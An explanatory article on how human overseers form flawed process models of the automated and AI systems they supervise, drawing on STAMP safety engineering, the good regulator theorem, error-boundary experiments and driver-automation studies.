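# Flawed process models: how human overseers misunderstand the AI systems they control

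## Controllers, feedback and process models

In system safety engineering, a process model is what a controller believes about the state of the thing it controls, how that thing behaves and how it will respond to action. The controller may be a person, an organisation or a program, and a program's "beliefs" are the values it stores. Safety engineers use the idea to explain accidents in which people acted sensibly on false beliefs. More recently, researchers have applied it to the people who oversee AI systems.

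On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with her bow doors open, flooded and capsized. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), puts the death toll at 193. The captain believed the doors were shut. Closing them was the job of the assistant boatswain, who was asleep in his cabin. The first officer was supposed to stay on deck until the doors had closed, but he had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule, as officers commonly did. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson notes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the captain could not see the doors from the wheelhouse and that no indicator light there showed their position, so he could not tell by looking whether they were open.

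The captain was a controller, and the ship, including her crew and doors, was his controlled process. Feedback is information from the process that lets the controller update the process model. The captain had no feedback about the doors, so his process model relied on an unchecked assumption that they were shut. Given that assumption, his order to sail was reasonable.

The *Herald* might have arrived safely even with her bow doors open. A few years earlier, one of her sister ships had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge that way without incident. Other factors contributed to the *Herald*'s capsize, including a car deck with no dividers to stop water running to one side. A controller can therefore act on a false model without causing an accident, so a safe outcome is poor evidence that the model was right.

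### Safety as a control problem

Leveson developed STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) because older methods handle accidents in which no part fails badly. Those methods treat an accident as a chain of failures, and the investigator looks for the part that broke or the person who made a mistake. This works for a corroded tank that bursts, but not for the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's software registered sensor noise as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines before the craft reached the surface. No part had to break for this to happen. The software followed its requirements, but the engineers had not accounted for such noise when they wrote them.

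In STAMP, safety means keeping a system's behaviour within limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints. One such constraint for a car ferry is that the doors must be closed before she leaves port. Somebody or something has to enforce each constraint, and an accident shows that the enforcement was inadequate. Control theory, from which Leveson borrows, sets four conditions for controlling any process:

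- **Goal:** the controller must have something to maintain, which in STAMP means the safety constraints it has to enforce.
- **Action:** the controller must be able to affect the state of the process.
- **Observability:** the controller must be able to find out what state the process is in.
- **Model:** the controller must have, or be, a model of the process.

A thermostat meets all four conditions. Its goal is a set temperature, it acts by switching a heater on and off, and it observes through a temperature sensor. Its process model holds little more than the current and set temperatures, with perhaps a rule or two about how the temperature changes. When the stored reading is below the setting, the thermostat turns the heater on. As the temperature rises, the sensor updates the stored reading, and the thermostat turns the heater off when that reading reaches the setting. Controlling air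 traffic requires a much larger model, but Leveson argues that any process model must contain the same types of information: how the variables should relate to one another, their current values, and how the process can change state.

The captain of the *Herald* had a goal and the power to act on it, since he could have kept the ship at its berth. But he lacked observability, so his process model was wrong.

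Suppose someone puts a hot lamp under the thermostat's sensor. The stored reading is 22 degrees but the room is at 14, so the heater stays off. Leveson distinguishes four kinds of unsafe control action, and bad readings can lead a thermostat to produce all of them. It can give a command that is wrong in the circumstances, such as turning on the heater when the room is already too hot. It can fail to give a command that the situation requires, as with the lamp. It can give the right command too early or too late. Or it can stop heating too soon or continue too long, so that the room stays cold or overheats.

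The four kinds overlap somewhat. The order to sail from Zeebrugge could be classed as a wrong command or as a right one given too early, since it would have been safe once someone had shut the doors. The overlap does little harm, because the list serves mainly as a prompt. Analysts using STPA, the hazard analysis method based on STAMP, can take any command in a system and ask how it could lead to danger in each of the four ways.

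Leveson says that a mismatch between model and process "often" lies behind accidents, and "most often" behind those that arise from interactions between components. Leveson supports this with worked cases from aviation, spaceflight, shipping and the chemical industry, but offers no count over a representative sample. There is also some risk of circular reasoning, since an investigator who knows the outcome can nearly always find a belief that would explain what the operator did. The *Herald* is a good case partly because it doesn't depend on such guesswork. Anyone could check that the view and the light were missing.

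### How a model and its process come apart

Leveson names four ways a controller's process model can fail to match the process. The model may be wrong from the beginning, feedback may be missing or incorrect, the controller may update the model wrongly despite good feedback, or the controller may fail to allow for time lags.

A process model that is wrong from the beginning usually comes from design or training. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators were restarting the plant after a maintenance stop and warming up a reactor with ethylbenzene. Designers and operators believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst pellets in the reactor, so they thought a runaway reaction was impossible. Tests had shown that the original catalyst was nonreactive, but its composition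 later changed and nobody repeated the tests. The operators' model was therefore wrong before they began the restart. Models that are wrong from the beginning often result from an old change like this one that nobody passed on.

The same operators also lacked important feedback. They thought the reactor was starting up too slowly and added heat when it was already too hot. Their displays did not show how fast the temperature was rising, which is hard for a person to judge unaided, and the reactor had too few sensors to detect the hotspots that had formed.

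Wrong feedback can be worse than none, because it gives the controller no reason to check. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve to move and their panel wrongly indicated that it had. The indicator registered electrical power at the valve rather than the valve's position. Leveson cites the systems theory principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel".

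Wrong updating is described less often, but it is easy to recognise. On the lost Ariane 5 rocket, the inertial reference system (the unit that measures the rocket's motion) sent out an error message, which the control software received but misread as flight data. The software's stored value for the rocket's orientation no longer matched the real one, and the onboard computer sent unsafe commands to the engine nozzles.

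Time lags make a process model out of date even when every part of the loop works. A water utility can measure the chlorine left in its supply and learn quickly that something may be wrong, or it can have samples analysed, which is more accurate but slower. Until the results come back, the utility's model describes the water as it was when the sample was taken. Such an error may be brief, but whether it matters depends on how fast the process changes.

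No model is complete, and Leveson requires only that a model cover enough for the controller to use it without violating a safety constraint. Still, in Leveson's view, the most common flaw is a gap, where the model contains no appropriate response to some state or disturbance.

### The designer's model, the operator's model and the actual system

In practice, several people hold process models of the same system, and Leveson distinguishes two of these models from the system itself.

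The designer's model precedes the system and describes ideals and averages. A designer may assume that a valve closes in a certain average time, but the manufactured valves close in a range of times around that average. The actual system therefore differs from the design from the first day, and it keeps changing as people repair, modify and wear it out.

The operator's model, which Leveson also calls a mental model, comes partly from training and written procedures, which derive from the designer's model, and partly from experience with the actual system. Operators keep it up to date by trying things. Someone who picks up a rental car, for example, may test the brakes and steering before driving onto the motorway. Leveson argues that operators can learn the limits of safe behaviour only by occasionally crossing them. If that is right, automation that takes people "out of the loop" also takes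 away the experiments that would have shown them that the system had changed.

An operator who departs from a procedure because it no longer fits the plant is doing the job well, but one who does so because of a mistaken belief gets the blame, even if the belief was reasonable given the information available. The two cases look alike from the outside, and anyone judging the operator afterwards cannot use the written procedure to tell them apart, because it records the designer's model, which may be wrong. Leveson's test of correctness is that a process model should agree with both the current state of the process and the models that other controllers are using.

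### The loop with an AI system in it

Older machines gave their operators a good deal of feedback that no one had to plan. In the cab of an old train, a flickering gauge needle showed that the engine valves were opening and closing, and also that the gauge was connected and its needle free to move. Electrical and then computer controls let people work at a distance, but designers had to decide beforehand what the operator would need to see. If they failed to foresee a situation, they probably also failed to provide the display for it.

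When a program does the controlling and a person supervises the program, the person has two things to understand. Leveson made the point about automation in general: supervisors need one process model of the process and another of the automated controller. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to AI. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, takes over the four conditions and extends the last one, so that a human controller must also have a model of how the AI behaves. (Dobbe uses the phrase "process model" for the whole loop with its four conditions. Leveson's narrower sense, the controller's beliefs, is the one in use here.)

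The thermostat example shows why the extra model matters. A householder who feels cold while the display reads 22 degrees can work out that the thermostat is faulty, because the cold is feedback that does not pass through the thermostat. A landlord reading the same display from another town has no such feedback and would conclude that the flat is warm. To suspect an error, the landlord would need to know something about the device, such as that a lamp near the sensor will make it read too high. Leveson therefore recommends that human supervisors get direct input from the process, so that they can tell when the automation is supplying false information.

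In the redrawn loop, the AI system acts on some piece of work and receives feedback from it. The human overseer controls the AI system by instructing, approving, correcting or stopping it. The overseer learns about the work partly from the work itself and partly, sometimes entirely, through the AI system's output. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a dual role, in which an AI system can be both a controller and a controlled process.

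An overseer's process model should also include the setting in which the AI system operates. *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists three things that a human controller has beliefs about: the environment, the automated controller and the controlled process. Dobbe (2025) gives the general reason in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*: safety is a property of the whole system, including people and organisations, so nobody can establish it by examining the AI model alone.

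Dobbe's earlier chapter gives an example of a process model that leaves too much out. Dutch authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefits fraud, and a risk classification system played a part in the decisions. Many of the families went heavily into debt, and some lost their homes. Dobbe argues that the process model should have included the effects of a wrong classification on a family's finances and health, because officials could then have set a constraint against that harm. The scandal was still under investigation when he wrote, and he is applying the four conditions in retrospect. The flaw he describes differs from the one in the *Herald* case, where the captain had a false belief about his doors, because on Dobbe's account the officials' model omitted the harm altogether.

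Safety constraints for AI can require the overseer to know a great deal about the system. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards and oversight must at all times match or exceed the actual capabilities and autonomy of the AI model in use. To enforce this constraint, an overseer must know what the model's actual capabilities are.

Discussions of failed oversight often also use the terms automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it and using one's own judgement, though how much it explains is debated. Complacency is monitoring an automated system less closely than the situation requires. Both terms describe the overseer's behaviour, whereas a process model consists of the overseer's beliefs about the system. A person may fail to check an output because they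 wrongly believe the system is reliable on that kind of case.

### Controllers above controllers

In STAMP, each controller is part of a hierarchy, and the overseer is seldom at the top. Managers control operators, company leadership controls managers, and regulators set limits for the company. Constraints pass down as rules, budgets and work instructions, while feedback passes up as reports, audits and accounts of incidents.

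Controllers at every level of the hierarchy need a process model, but what it must cover depends on the level. In Leveson's example, the manager of an oil refinery needs to know how well the staff maintain the safety equipment, how well trained they are and how far they follow the safety requirements. The chief executive of the parent company needs less detail about any one refinery and a broader view of them all. Both learn about the process mostly from the people below them, who can hold false beliefs and honestly report them up the hierarchy.

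Delays also tend to be longer at higher levels of the control hierarchy. An operator may see the result of an action within seconds, while a standard can take years to write or change and may by then lag behind the technology it covers. At Moerdijk, the regulators relied on annual inspections, in which they confirmed that Shell had the right documented procedures and made a few spot checks on whether anyone used them. The inspections gave them a reasonably accurate model of Shell's documentation, but Shell was not following its own safety management system, and the inspectors either did not notice or did not react.

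Controllers on the same level can mislead one another without anybody reporting anything false. The United States lost a Milstar satellite because of a typing error in a file that the launch vehicle's software used to steer. Several groups helped test that software, but none of them ran it with the actual file, and each believed that another group was doing so.

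## What an overseer must know about an AI system

Control theory requires every controller to have a model of the process it controls, but doesn't specify how much the model must contain. Nobody can know everything about an AI system, and most of that knowledge would not help an overseer decide whether to accept the system's output. People often cite a theorem from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, as proof that a controller needs a model, but the theorem requires little of that model.

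### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, considered a system that can be in various states, a regulator that responds to each state with some action, and the outcomes that result. Each combination of state and action produces one outcome, and the states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator counts as optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible. The measure of predictability is entropy,

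H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes become more varied.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes turns the heater on in a cold room and sometimes leaves it off, so that the room ends up warm in some cases and cold in others. The regulator could instead favour whichever outcome was already more common overall. That would make the outcomes more predictable and lower the entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. Therefore, in any given state, every action an optimal regulator might take leads to the same outcome. If there are several such actions, a designer can keep one and drop the others without changing any outcome. Doing this for every state produces the simplest optimal regulator, whose action depends only on the state of the system. This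 dependence is a mapping h from the set of states S to the set of actions R.

In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping. A thermostat is a model of the room in this sense, although nobody could learn much about the room by studying one. A regulator that always took the same action would also qualify if that action were best in every state. To be "good", a regulator only has to keep the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. A heater that held a room at exactly 5 degrees would meet this standard, with an entropy of zero, even if the people in the room were too cold.

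Conant and Ashby acknowledged that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, but only if it is unnecessarily complicated. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), critics usually complain that the theorem defines "model" and "goodness" loosely and that its proof does not clearly establish the headline claim. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2023) objects that making a model usually means working out a system's structure from some information about it, and that in this sense the claim is false. On Wentworth's reading, the theorem shows that a noise-free optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the system's state and then chose an action, whether or not it does so internally. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

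*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version of the theorem. The paper calls an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting conditions, the agent and its environment stay within acceptable limits indefinitely. It proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them in response to what it senses. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. The theorem has to allow for trivial beliefs because artificial life researchers have built many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model.

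The part of the mathematics that carries over to human overseers is the mapping from states to actions. An overseer must be able to distinguish states that call for different actions, but can ignore differences between states that call for the same action. The captain of the *Herald* needed to be able to tell whether the doors were open, but did not need to know how the hinges worked. The mathematics therefore does not show that an overseer needs a detailed picture of how an AI system works. It also does not explain how a person comes to know the state, because the proof lets the regulator respond to the true state from the start.

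### Testing a user's model against the machine

For conventional automation, engineers can check by calculation whether a user's model makes the necessary distinctions. An autopilot has a limited number of modes, and its designers wrote the rules for switching between them. Engineers can describe the modes and rules as a state machine, which lists the states and the events that lead from one to another. They then write a second, simpler state machine for what the user believes. A program runs the two side by side through every possible sequence of events and finds where the user would predict the wrong behaviour.

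Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, applied this method to an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic missions in simulators. It was a case of mode confusion, in which an automated system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes. The crew had clearance to climb to 5,000 feet and stay there. The captain armed "altitude capture", a function that ends a climb at the selected altitude. Near 5,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly, and the switch disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and with altitude capture disarmed, nothing remained to end the climb. The aircraft went through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet a minute. The captain said, "Oops,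 it didn't arm," and levelled off at about 5,500 feet. In fact, the function had armed, but the autopilot's mode switch had then disarmed it.

To analyse the incident, Rushby assumed a pilot with a simple and plausible model: once the pilot has armed altitude capture, it stays armed until the aircraft reaches the selected altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two state machines then go through these steps:

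| Event | Autopilot's mode | Capture function | Will the climb end at 5,000 feet? | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Climbing | Off | No | No |
| Pilot arms altitude capture | Climbing | Armed | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears 5,000 feet | Levelling off | Off | Yes | Yes |
| Pilot adjusts rate of climb | Climbing | Off | No | Yes |

The pilot's model leaves out the levelling-off mode. This does no harm in the third row, because the pilot still correctly predicts that the climb will end. The omission matters only in the last row, after an action that would have been harmless a few seconds earlier. Rushby's program found this sequence in about a quarter of a second.

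Repairing the design proved harder than finding the fault. Leveson and a colleague had already analysed the same incident by hand and proposed keeping the capture function armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby made that change and ran the search again, he found a new mismatch. A pilot who pressed "altitude hold" during the climb would unexpectedly disarm the capture function. A further repair exposed another mismatch, but after one more change the program found no errors in any sequence. Rushby had kept the pilot's simple model the same and changed the machine until that model was good enough.

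Rushby also tried a forgetful pilot, whose belief about the capture function could flip at any moment. The search found many mismatches. Rushby then added a light showing whether the function was armed and had the pilot check it before each action. Some mismatches remained between actions, but none led the pilot to mispredict what an action would do, so Rushby regarded them as unimportant. A display that leaves out something the pilot needs to know can also make correct prediction impossible. Rushby cites an autopilot then in use for which Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann had described this problem.

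The same kind of search works on other machines. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) applied it to a system for drivers and found 52 transitions that broke at least one of their rules for keeping the driver informed of the system's internal state. The result is only as good as the two state machines. Rushby did not know whether his description matched the real autopilot, and the pilot's model was a plausible guess of the kind one might draw from training materials. The method also does not account for a pilot who knows the rules but is too busy to recall them.

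### Why a learned system needs a different test

Rushby could write down the autopilot's rules because engineers had already written them, but nobody writes the rules that an AI system learns from data. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) points out that even the developers have to test such a system to find out what it has learned. In principle, one could treat a neural network as an enormous state machine, but its states would not correspond to anything an overseer could recognise, such as climbing or levelling off. Language models are even harder to describe because they accept any text and can give different answers to the same question.

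*Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* (Saßmannshausen and Wagener, 2026) argues that people base their expectations of AI on deterministic machines or human teamwork, and that both mislead them. Unlike a calculator, a language model may add correctly today and incorrectly tomorrow. It may also solve hard equations but fail at easy ones, which people wouldn't expect of a human colleague.

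The overseer can instead learn the system's error boundary, which separates the cases the system gets right from those it gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi et al., 2019) defines this boundary as a function that takes a case and the system's answer and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if it isn't. The overseer's mental model is a second function, which returns "true" for the cases in which the overseer would trust the system. When the two functions return different values, the overseer either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a right one.

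The two functions may also work from different information. A doctor may know that a patient does not take prescribed medicine, while the AI system has only the health record. Sometimes the system uses a detail that the overseer cannot see, and its errors may then look random to the overseer even though they follow a strict rule.

Knowing how a system works is different from knowing when it fails, and can even interfere with oversight. *From Use to Oversight* describes an experiment in which 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Participants who were given a description of the assistant's internal workings understood it better and found it more usable than those given other descriptions, but they also left more grammatical errors in their letters. The sample was small and the task minor, but an overseer who can explain a system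 correctly may still be no better at catching its mistakes.

### How people learn an error boundary

Bansal and colleagues tested which boundaries people can learn. Participants played an assembly-line game in which an AI system called Marvin advised them whether each object was defective. They could accept Marvin's advice or press a button to get the right answer. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, accepting wrong advice cost 16, and pressing the button earned nothing. The experimenters had assigned the defects at random, so participants could not learn to judge the objects themselves and could do well only by learning which objects Marvin got wrong.

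One participant, for example, learned gradually when to distrust Marvin, which was wrong about all small circles and nothing else. The participant first learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to distrust those, then made another mistake on a red one, and finally worked out that colour did not matter. Most of the participant's mistakes came in the first 45 rounds, and for much of that time the participant's belief about Marvin was true but too narrow.

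Participants scored higher when a single condition described the errors, such as "red and square", than when there were two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". They generally scored lower when each object had more visible features, since they had more possible rules to consider. They also found the rule harder to learn when Marvin's errors followed it less consistently. When Marvin was wrong about 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and none of the others, participants' choices still improved with practice. But when Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects that fitted the rule and 15% of the rest, the share of participants choosing correctly stayed close to half.

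That last result may have another cause. At an error rate of 15%, accepting Marvin's advice outside the rule earned an average of only 1 cent, compared with 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there. Some participants may have seen little reason to accept the advice, whether or not they had learned the rule. The experimenters also dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of participants, so the results describe people who were better than average at the game. Participants learned the outcome of each decision immediately, which few overseers do.

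Despite these reservations, the experiment is a reason not to choose AI systems by accuracy alone. Equally accurate systems can differ in how easily people learn when they err, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that a slightly less accurate system with a simpler error boundary may sometimes give better results. They also warn that an update can change a boundary people have already learned.

Marvin's objects had a few visible features, whereas a language model can receive almost any question. Nobody can try them all, so users have to generalise from the answers they happen to see. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied how they do this. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers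 collected 18,972 such judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. A wrong answer was more likely than a right one to change their estimate, and failure on an easy question tended to lower their expectations for a hard one. This is a sensible way to judge people, but it fails for a system that can answer an economics question requiring calculation and then get a basic arithmetic problem wrong, as in one example from Vafa and colleagues.

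A more capable model can serve its users worse if they misjudge what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Users who see the second model solve advanced problems may conclude that it can do all mathematics and give it single-variable problems too, which it gets wrong. Users of the first model see its limits, give it only arithmetic, and get fewer wrong answers.

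To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them on how well their performance matched what people would expect. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest, at 0.569, if a user would rely on any answer with a better than even chance of being right. If the user required 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, though the best score, from a much smaller model, was only slightly higher, at 0.392. The expectations came from a program trained on survey answers, and no participant chose tasks for a model in real use. Developers have since replaced all eight models with far more capable ones, so the scores don't describe current models. But greater capability does not by itself remove the problem, because people who see more impressive successes may also infer more from them.

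*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested how people react to an AI tool that fails on easy tasks. Its 577 participants, all American adults, saw the tool make ten attempts to draw a diagram. The tool failed once, three times or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use it on further diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. Participants who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid slightly less than those who had seen it fail on complex ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

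Those bids changed much less than the error rates did. A person who cared only about the money and expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so some may also have allowed for their own mistakes. An average bid measures overall reliance, and it alone can't show whether people knew which diagrams were risky. Anthis and colleagues suggest that what matters is how clearly users can see where a tool will fail, whether or not its failures resemble a person's. For example, people rely on calculators, which are very predictable but nothing like people.

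There is still little evidence about which patterns of error people can cope with. In July 2026, *Navigating AI Errors*, a paper in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, noted that little earlier research had compared these patterns.

### When a model is good enough

An overseer who knows how often an AI system is wrong may still lose a great deal by not knowing which kinds of cases it gets wrong. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases, 900 ordinary and 100 rare. It errs in 1% of the ordinary cases and 31% of the rare ones, so it makes 9 + 31 = 40 errors, an overall error rate of 4%. The overseer can check any case, and a check always finds the error if there is one. Each check counts as a loss of 1, and each missed error as a loss of 20.

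| Policy | Cost of checks | Errors missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 40 | 800 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Check only the rare cases | 100 | 9 | 280 |
| Check only the ordinary cases | 900 | 31 | 1,520 |

A check is worth its cost when the chance of an error is above 5%. An overseer who believes that every case carries a 4% risk will therefore accept them all, at a total cost of 800. The reasoning is sound and 4% is the correct average, but the process model is flawed because it puts the risk of the rare cases below 5% when it is actually above. An overseer who mistakes the ordinary cases for the risky ones, and checks only those, does worse than one who checks nothing.

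The overseer does not need exact figures. One who thinks that rare cases go wrong 10% of the time underestimates the risk by a factor of three but will still check them, so the cost is only 280. Partial knowledge also helps. If the overseer can recognise only 60 of the 100 rare cases, and those 60 are no more error-prone than the other 40, the expected cost is 488.

How much the overseer needs to know also depends on the stakes. If a missed error cost 200, even the ordinary cases would be worth checking, so the overseer could check everything without knowing the boundary. If a missed error still cost 20 but the 40 errors were scattered at random over all 1,000 cases, knowing the boundary could not bring the cost below 800, and only a better system or a cheaper check would reduce it.

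The boundary in the original example is simple, but the overseer still has to find it. A random check of 100 cases would turn up about four errors, three of them among the ten or so rare cases in the sample. An overseer who separates rare cases from ordinary ones would see a strong hint of the boundary. One who only counts errors would get about 4%, which matches the overall figure and gives no reason to look further.

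## Drivers who start with wrong expectations of their car's automation

Drivers usually form beliefs about a car's automation from advertisements, dealers, news reports and the product's name before they first switch it on. If those beliefs are false, the driver has what Leveson calls a process model that is wrong from the beginning.

Many new cars can steer and control their speed at the same time while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. SAE, the engineering society whose scale of driving automation the industry uses, calls this Level 2, or partial automation. The driver oversees the car and needs to know which hazards it will not handle. Those limits are hard to learn by driving, because the hazards are rare and the car may react to some of them but not others.

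### Names, manuals and advertisements

The owner's manual ought to be a driver's main source on these limits, but nobody knows how often drivers read it. *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021) looked at what else drivers might learn from. Its YouTube search for "Tesla Autopilot", Tesla's Level 2 system, returned about 204,000 results. Many of the videos probably kept within the limits Tesla describes, but the first page of results also showed drivers ignoring Tesla's warnings, and in one video the driver played cards with the system switched on. News articles called the system "self-driving". Russell and colleagues thought such material could give people unrealistic expectations, but they did not test whether it had.

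Features with similar names can also work differently. Russell and colleagues counted 39 car models with "lane centering" and another 147 with "lane keeping". Lane centering steers continuously and can usually follow a curve, while lane keeping only nudges the car back when it is about to leave its lane. A driver who is used to the first and rents a car with the second could easily expect too much of it.

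In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), California's motor vehicle department announced a legal ruling that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading names for Tesla's driver assistance features. Tesla had also advertised a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not do. The administrative law judge wrote of "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", according to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In February 2026 the department confirmed, in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing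 and would keep its licences.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had already raised the same concern in *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). It wrote that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control, whereas other manufacturers generally use words such as "assist" or "team". Advertising can also mislead drivers, even when the product's name does not. In a June 2026 letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office cited a Reuters investigation and argued that Tesla had promoted Full Self-Driving with weak safety statistics, and that these statistics might affect how drivers use it.

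A ruling that a name is misleading does not show how many drivers the name misled, or whether they supervised their cars less closely as a result. Owners who know the name have usually also watched the car drive, so the two influences are hard to separate. Russell and colleagues separated them in an experiment that varied only what drivers heard beforehand. Drivers whose training led them to expect more of the automation took their hands off the wheel more often.

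### Thirty minutes without a mistake

Experience corrects some false expectations. In a simulator experiment reviewed by Russell and colleagues, Beggiato and Krems (2013) had participants read one of three descriptions of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. One description was accurate, one left out the system's possible failures, and one included problems that would never occur. The participants began with different beliefs, which became more accurate as they used the system.

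Experience can also create false expectations. Itoh (2012), another study in the same review, found that some drivers in a simulator expected adaptive cruise control to brake for a vehicle that had already stopped. Itoh suggested that they expected this because they had repeatedly seen the system slow down behind vehicles that were coming to a stop. The two situations look much alike to a driver, but the system couldn't handle vehicles that had already stopped.

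In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied how drivers respond when a nearly faultless automated car meets something it cannot handle. Their 106 participants all worked for Volvo Cars, but none worked on automation or as a test driver. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo that drove itself around a test track near Gothenburg for 30 minutes, following another car at up to 70 km/h. The car in front then swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane, leaving the participant about three seconds before reaching it. The object had also been briefly visible more than ten seconds ahead, before the leading car hid it again.

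The researchers told the first 30 participants little more than to supervise the car, and programmed the car to brake by itself for the object. Eleven participants looked away from the road for more than eight seconds at a time. One was asleep when the car reached the object, and only six steered away from the object.

The researchers tried to improve both the attention and the understanding of the other 76 participants. If a participant looked away for too long, the dashboard displayed a message to watch the road. Some participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Sixteen read a two-page manual about the car's limits and their duty to intervene. The other 60 had half an hour of training, in which they learned that the car did not detect objects on the road and that they would have to brake or steer. Most of them had this training between one day and two weeks before the drive.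 This time the car did not brake for the object.

| Instruction | Reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on road | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on road | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Eyes on road, hands on wheel | Car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. Crash rates did not differ significantly between the groups, but with about 15 drivers in each, only a large difference would have been statistically significant. The reminders improved attention. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, these drivers were looking at the road ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. The five who crashed after reading the manual all kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds.

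When asked afterwards why they had not acted, drivers who crashed mostly said that they had trusted the car. One had been about to steer but thought the car would do it. Another explained that the car "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". That was true, but half an hour of following another car had tested only the Volvo's steering and distance keeping, not whether it would stop for an object in the road. Drivers had been told about that part of the car's error boundary in training, but Victor and colleagues suggest that trust built up while driving may override such instruction.

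One group, the 16 drivers who had read the manual, did see the car fail before it reached the bag. After 15 minutes, each driver's car drifted into the next lane and stayed there for at least eight seconds unless the driver steered it back. Six drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. Victor and colleagues offer two possible explanations, that seeing one kind of failure may not prepare drivers for another, or that the drivers may have regained their trust within 15 minutes.

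### What the drivers who crashed expected

After the drive, participants rated how far they had trusted the car to handle the object, on a scale from 1 to 7. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) compared these ratings with video of the same 76 drivers. Of these drivers, 46 had high trust, 26 had low trust and four were in between. All 21 who crashed were in the high-trust group. A separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act.

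High-trust and low-trust drivers first looked surprised at about the same time, some seven and a half seconds before reaching the object. But the typical high-trust driver began to steer 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. At 70 km/h, those times correspond to distances of about 21 and 37 metres. About a third of the drivers who crashed never touched the wheel, about half never steered, and none braked. Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel steered no earlier than the others.

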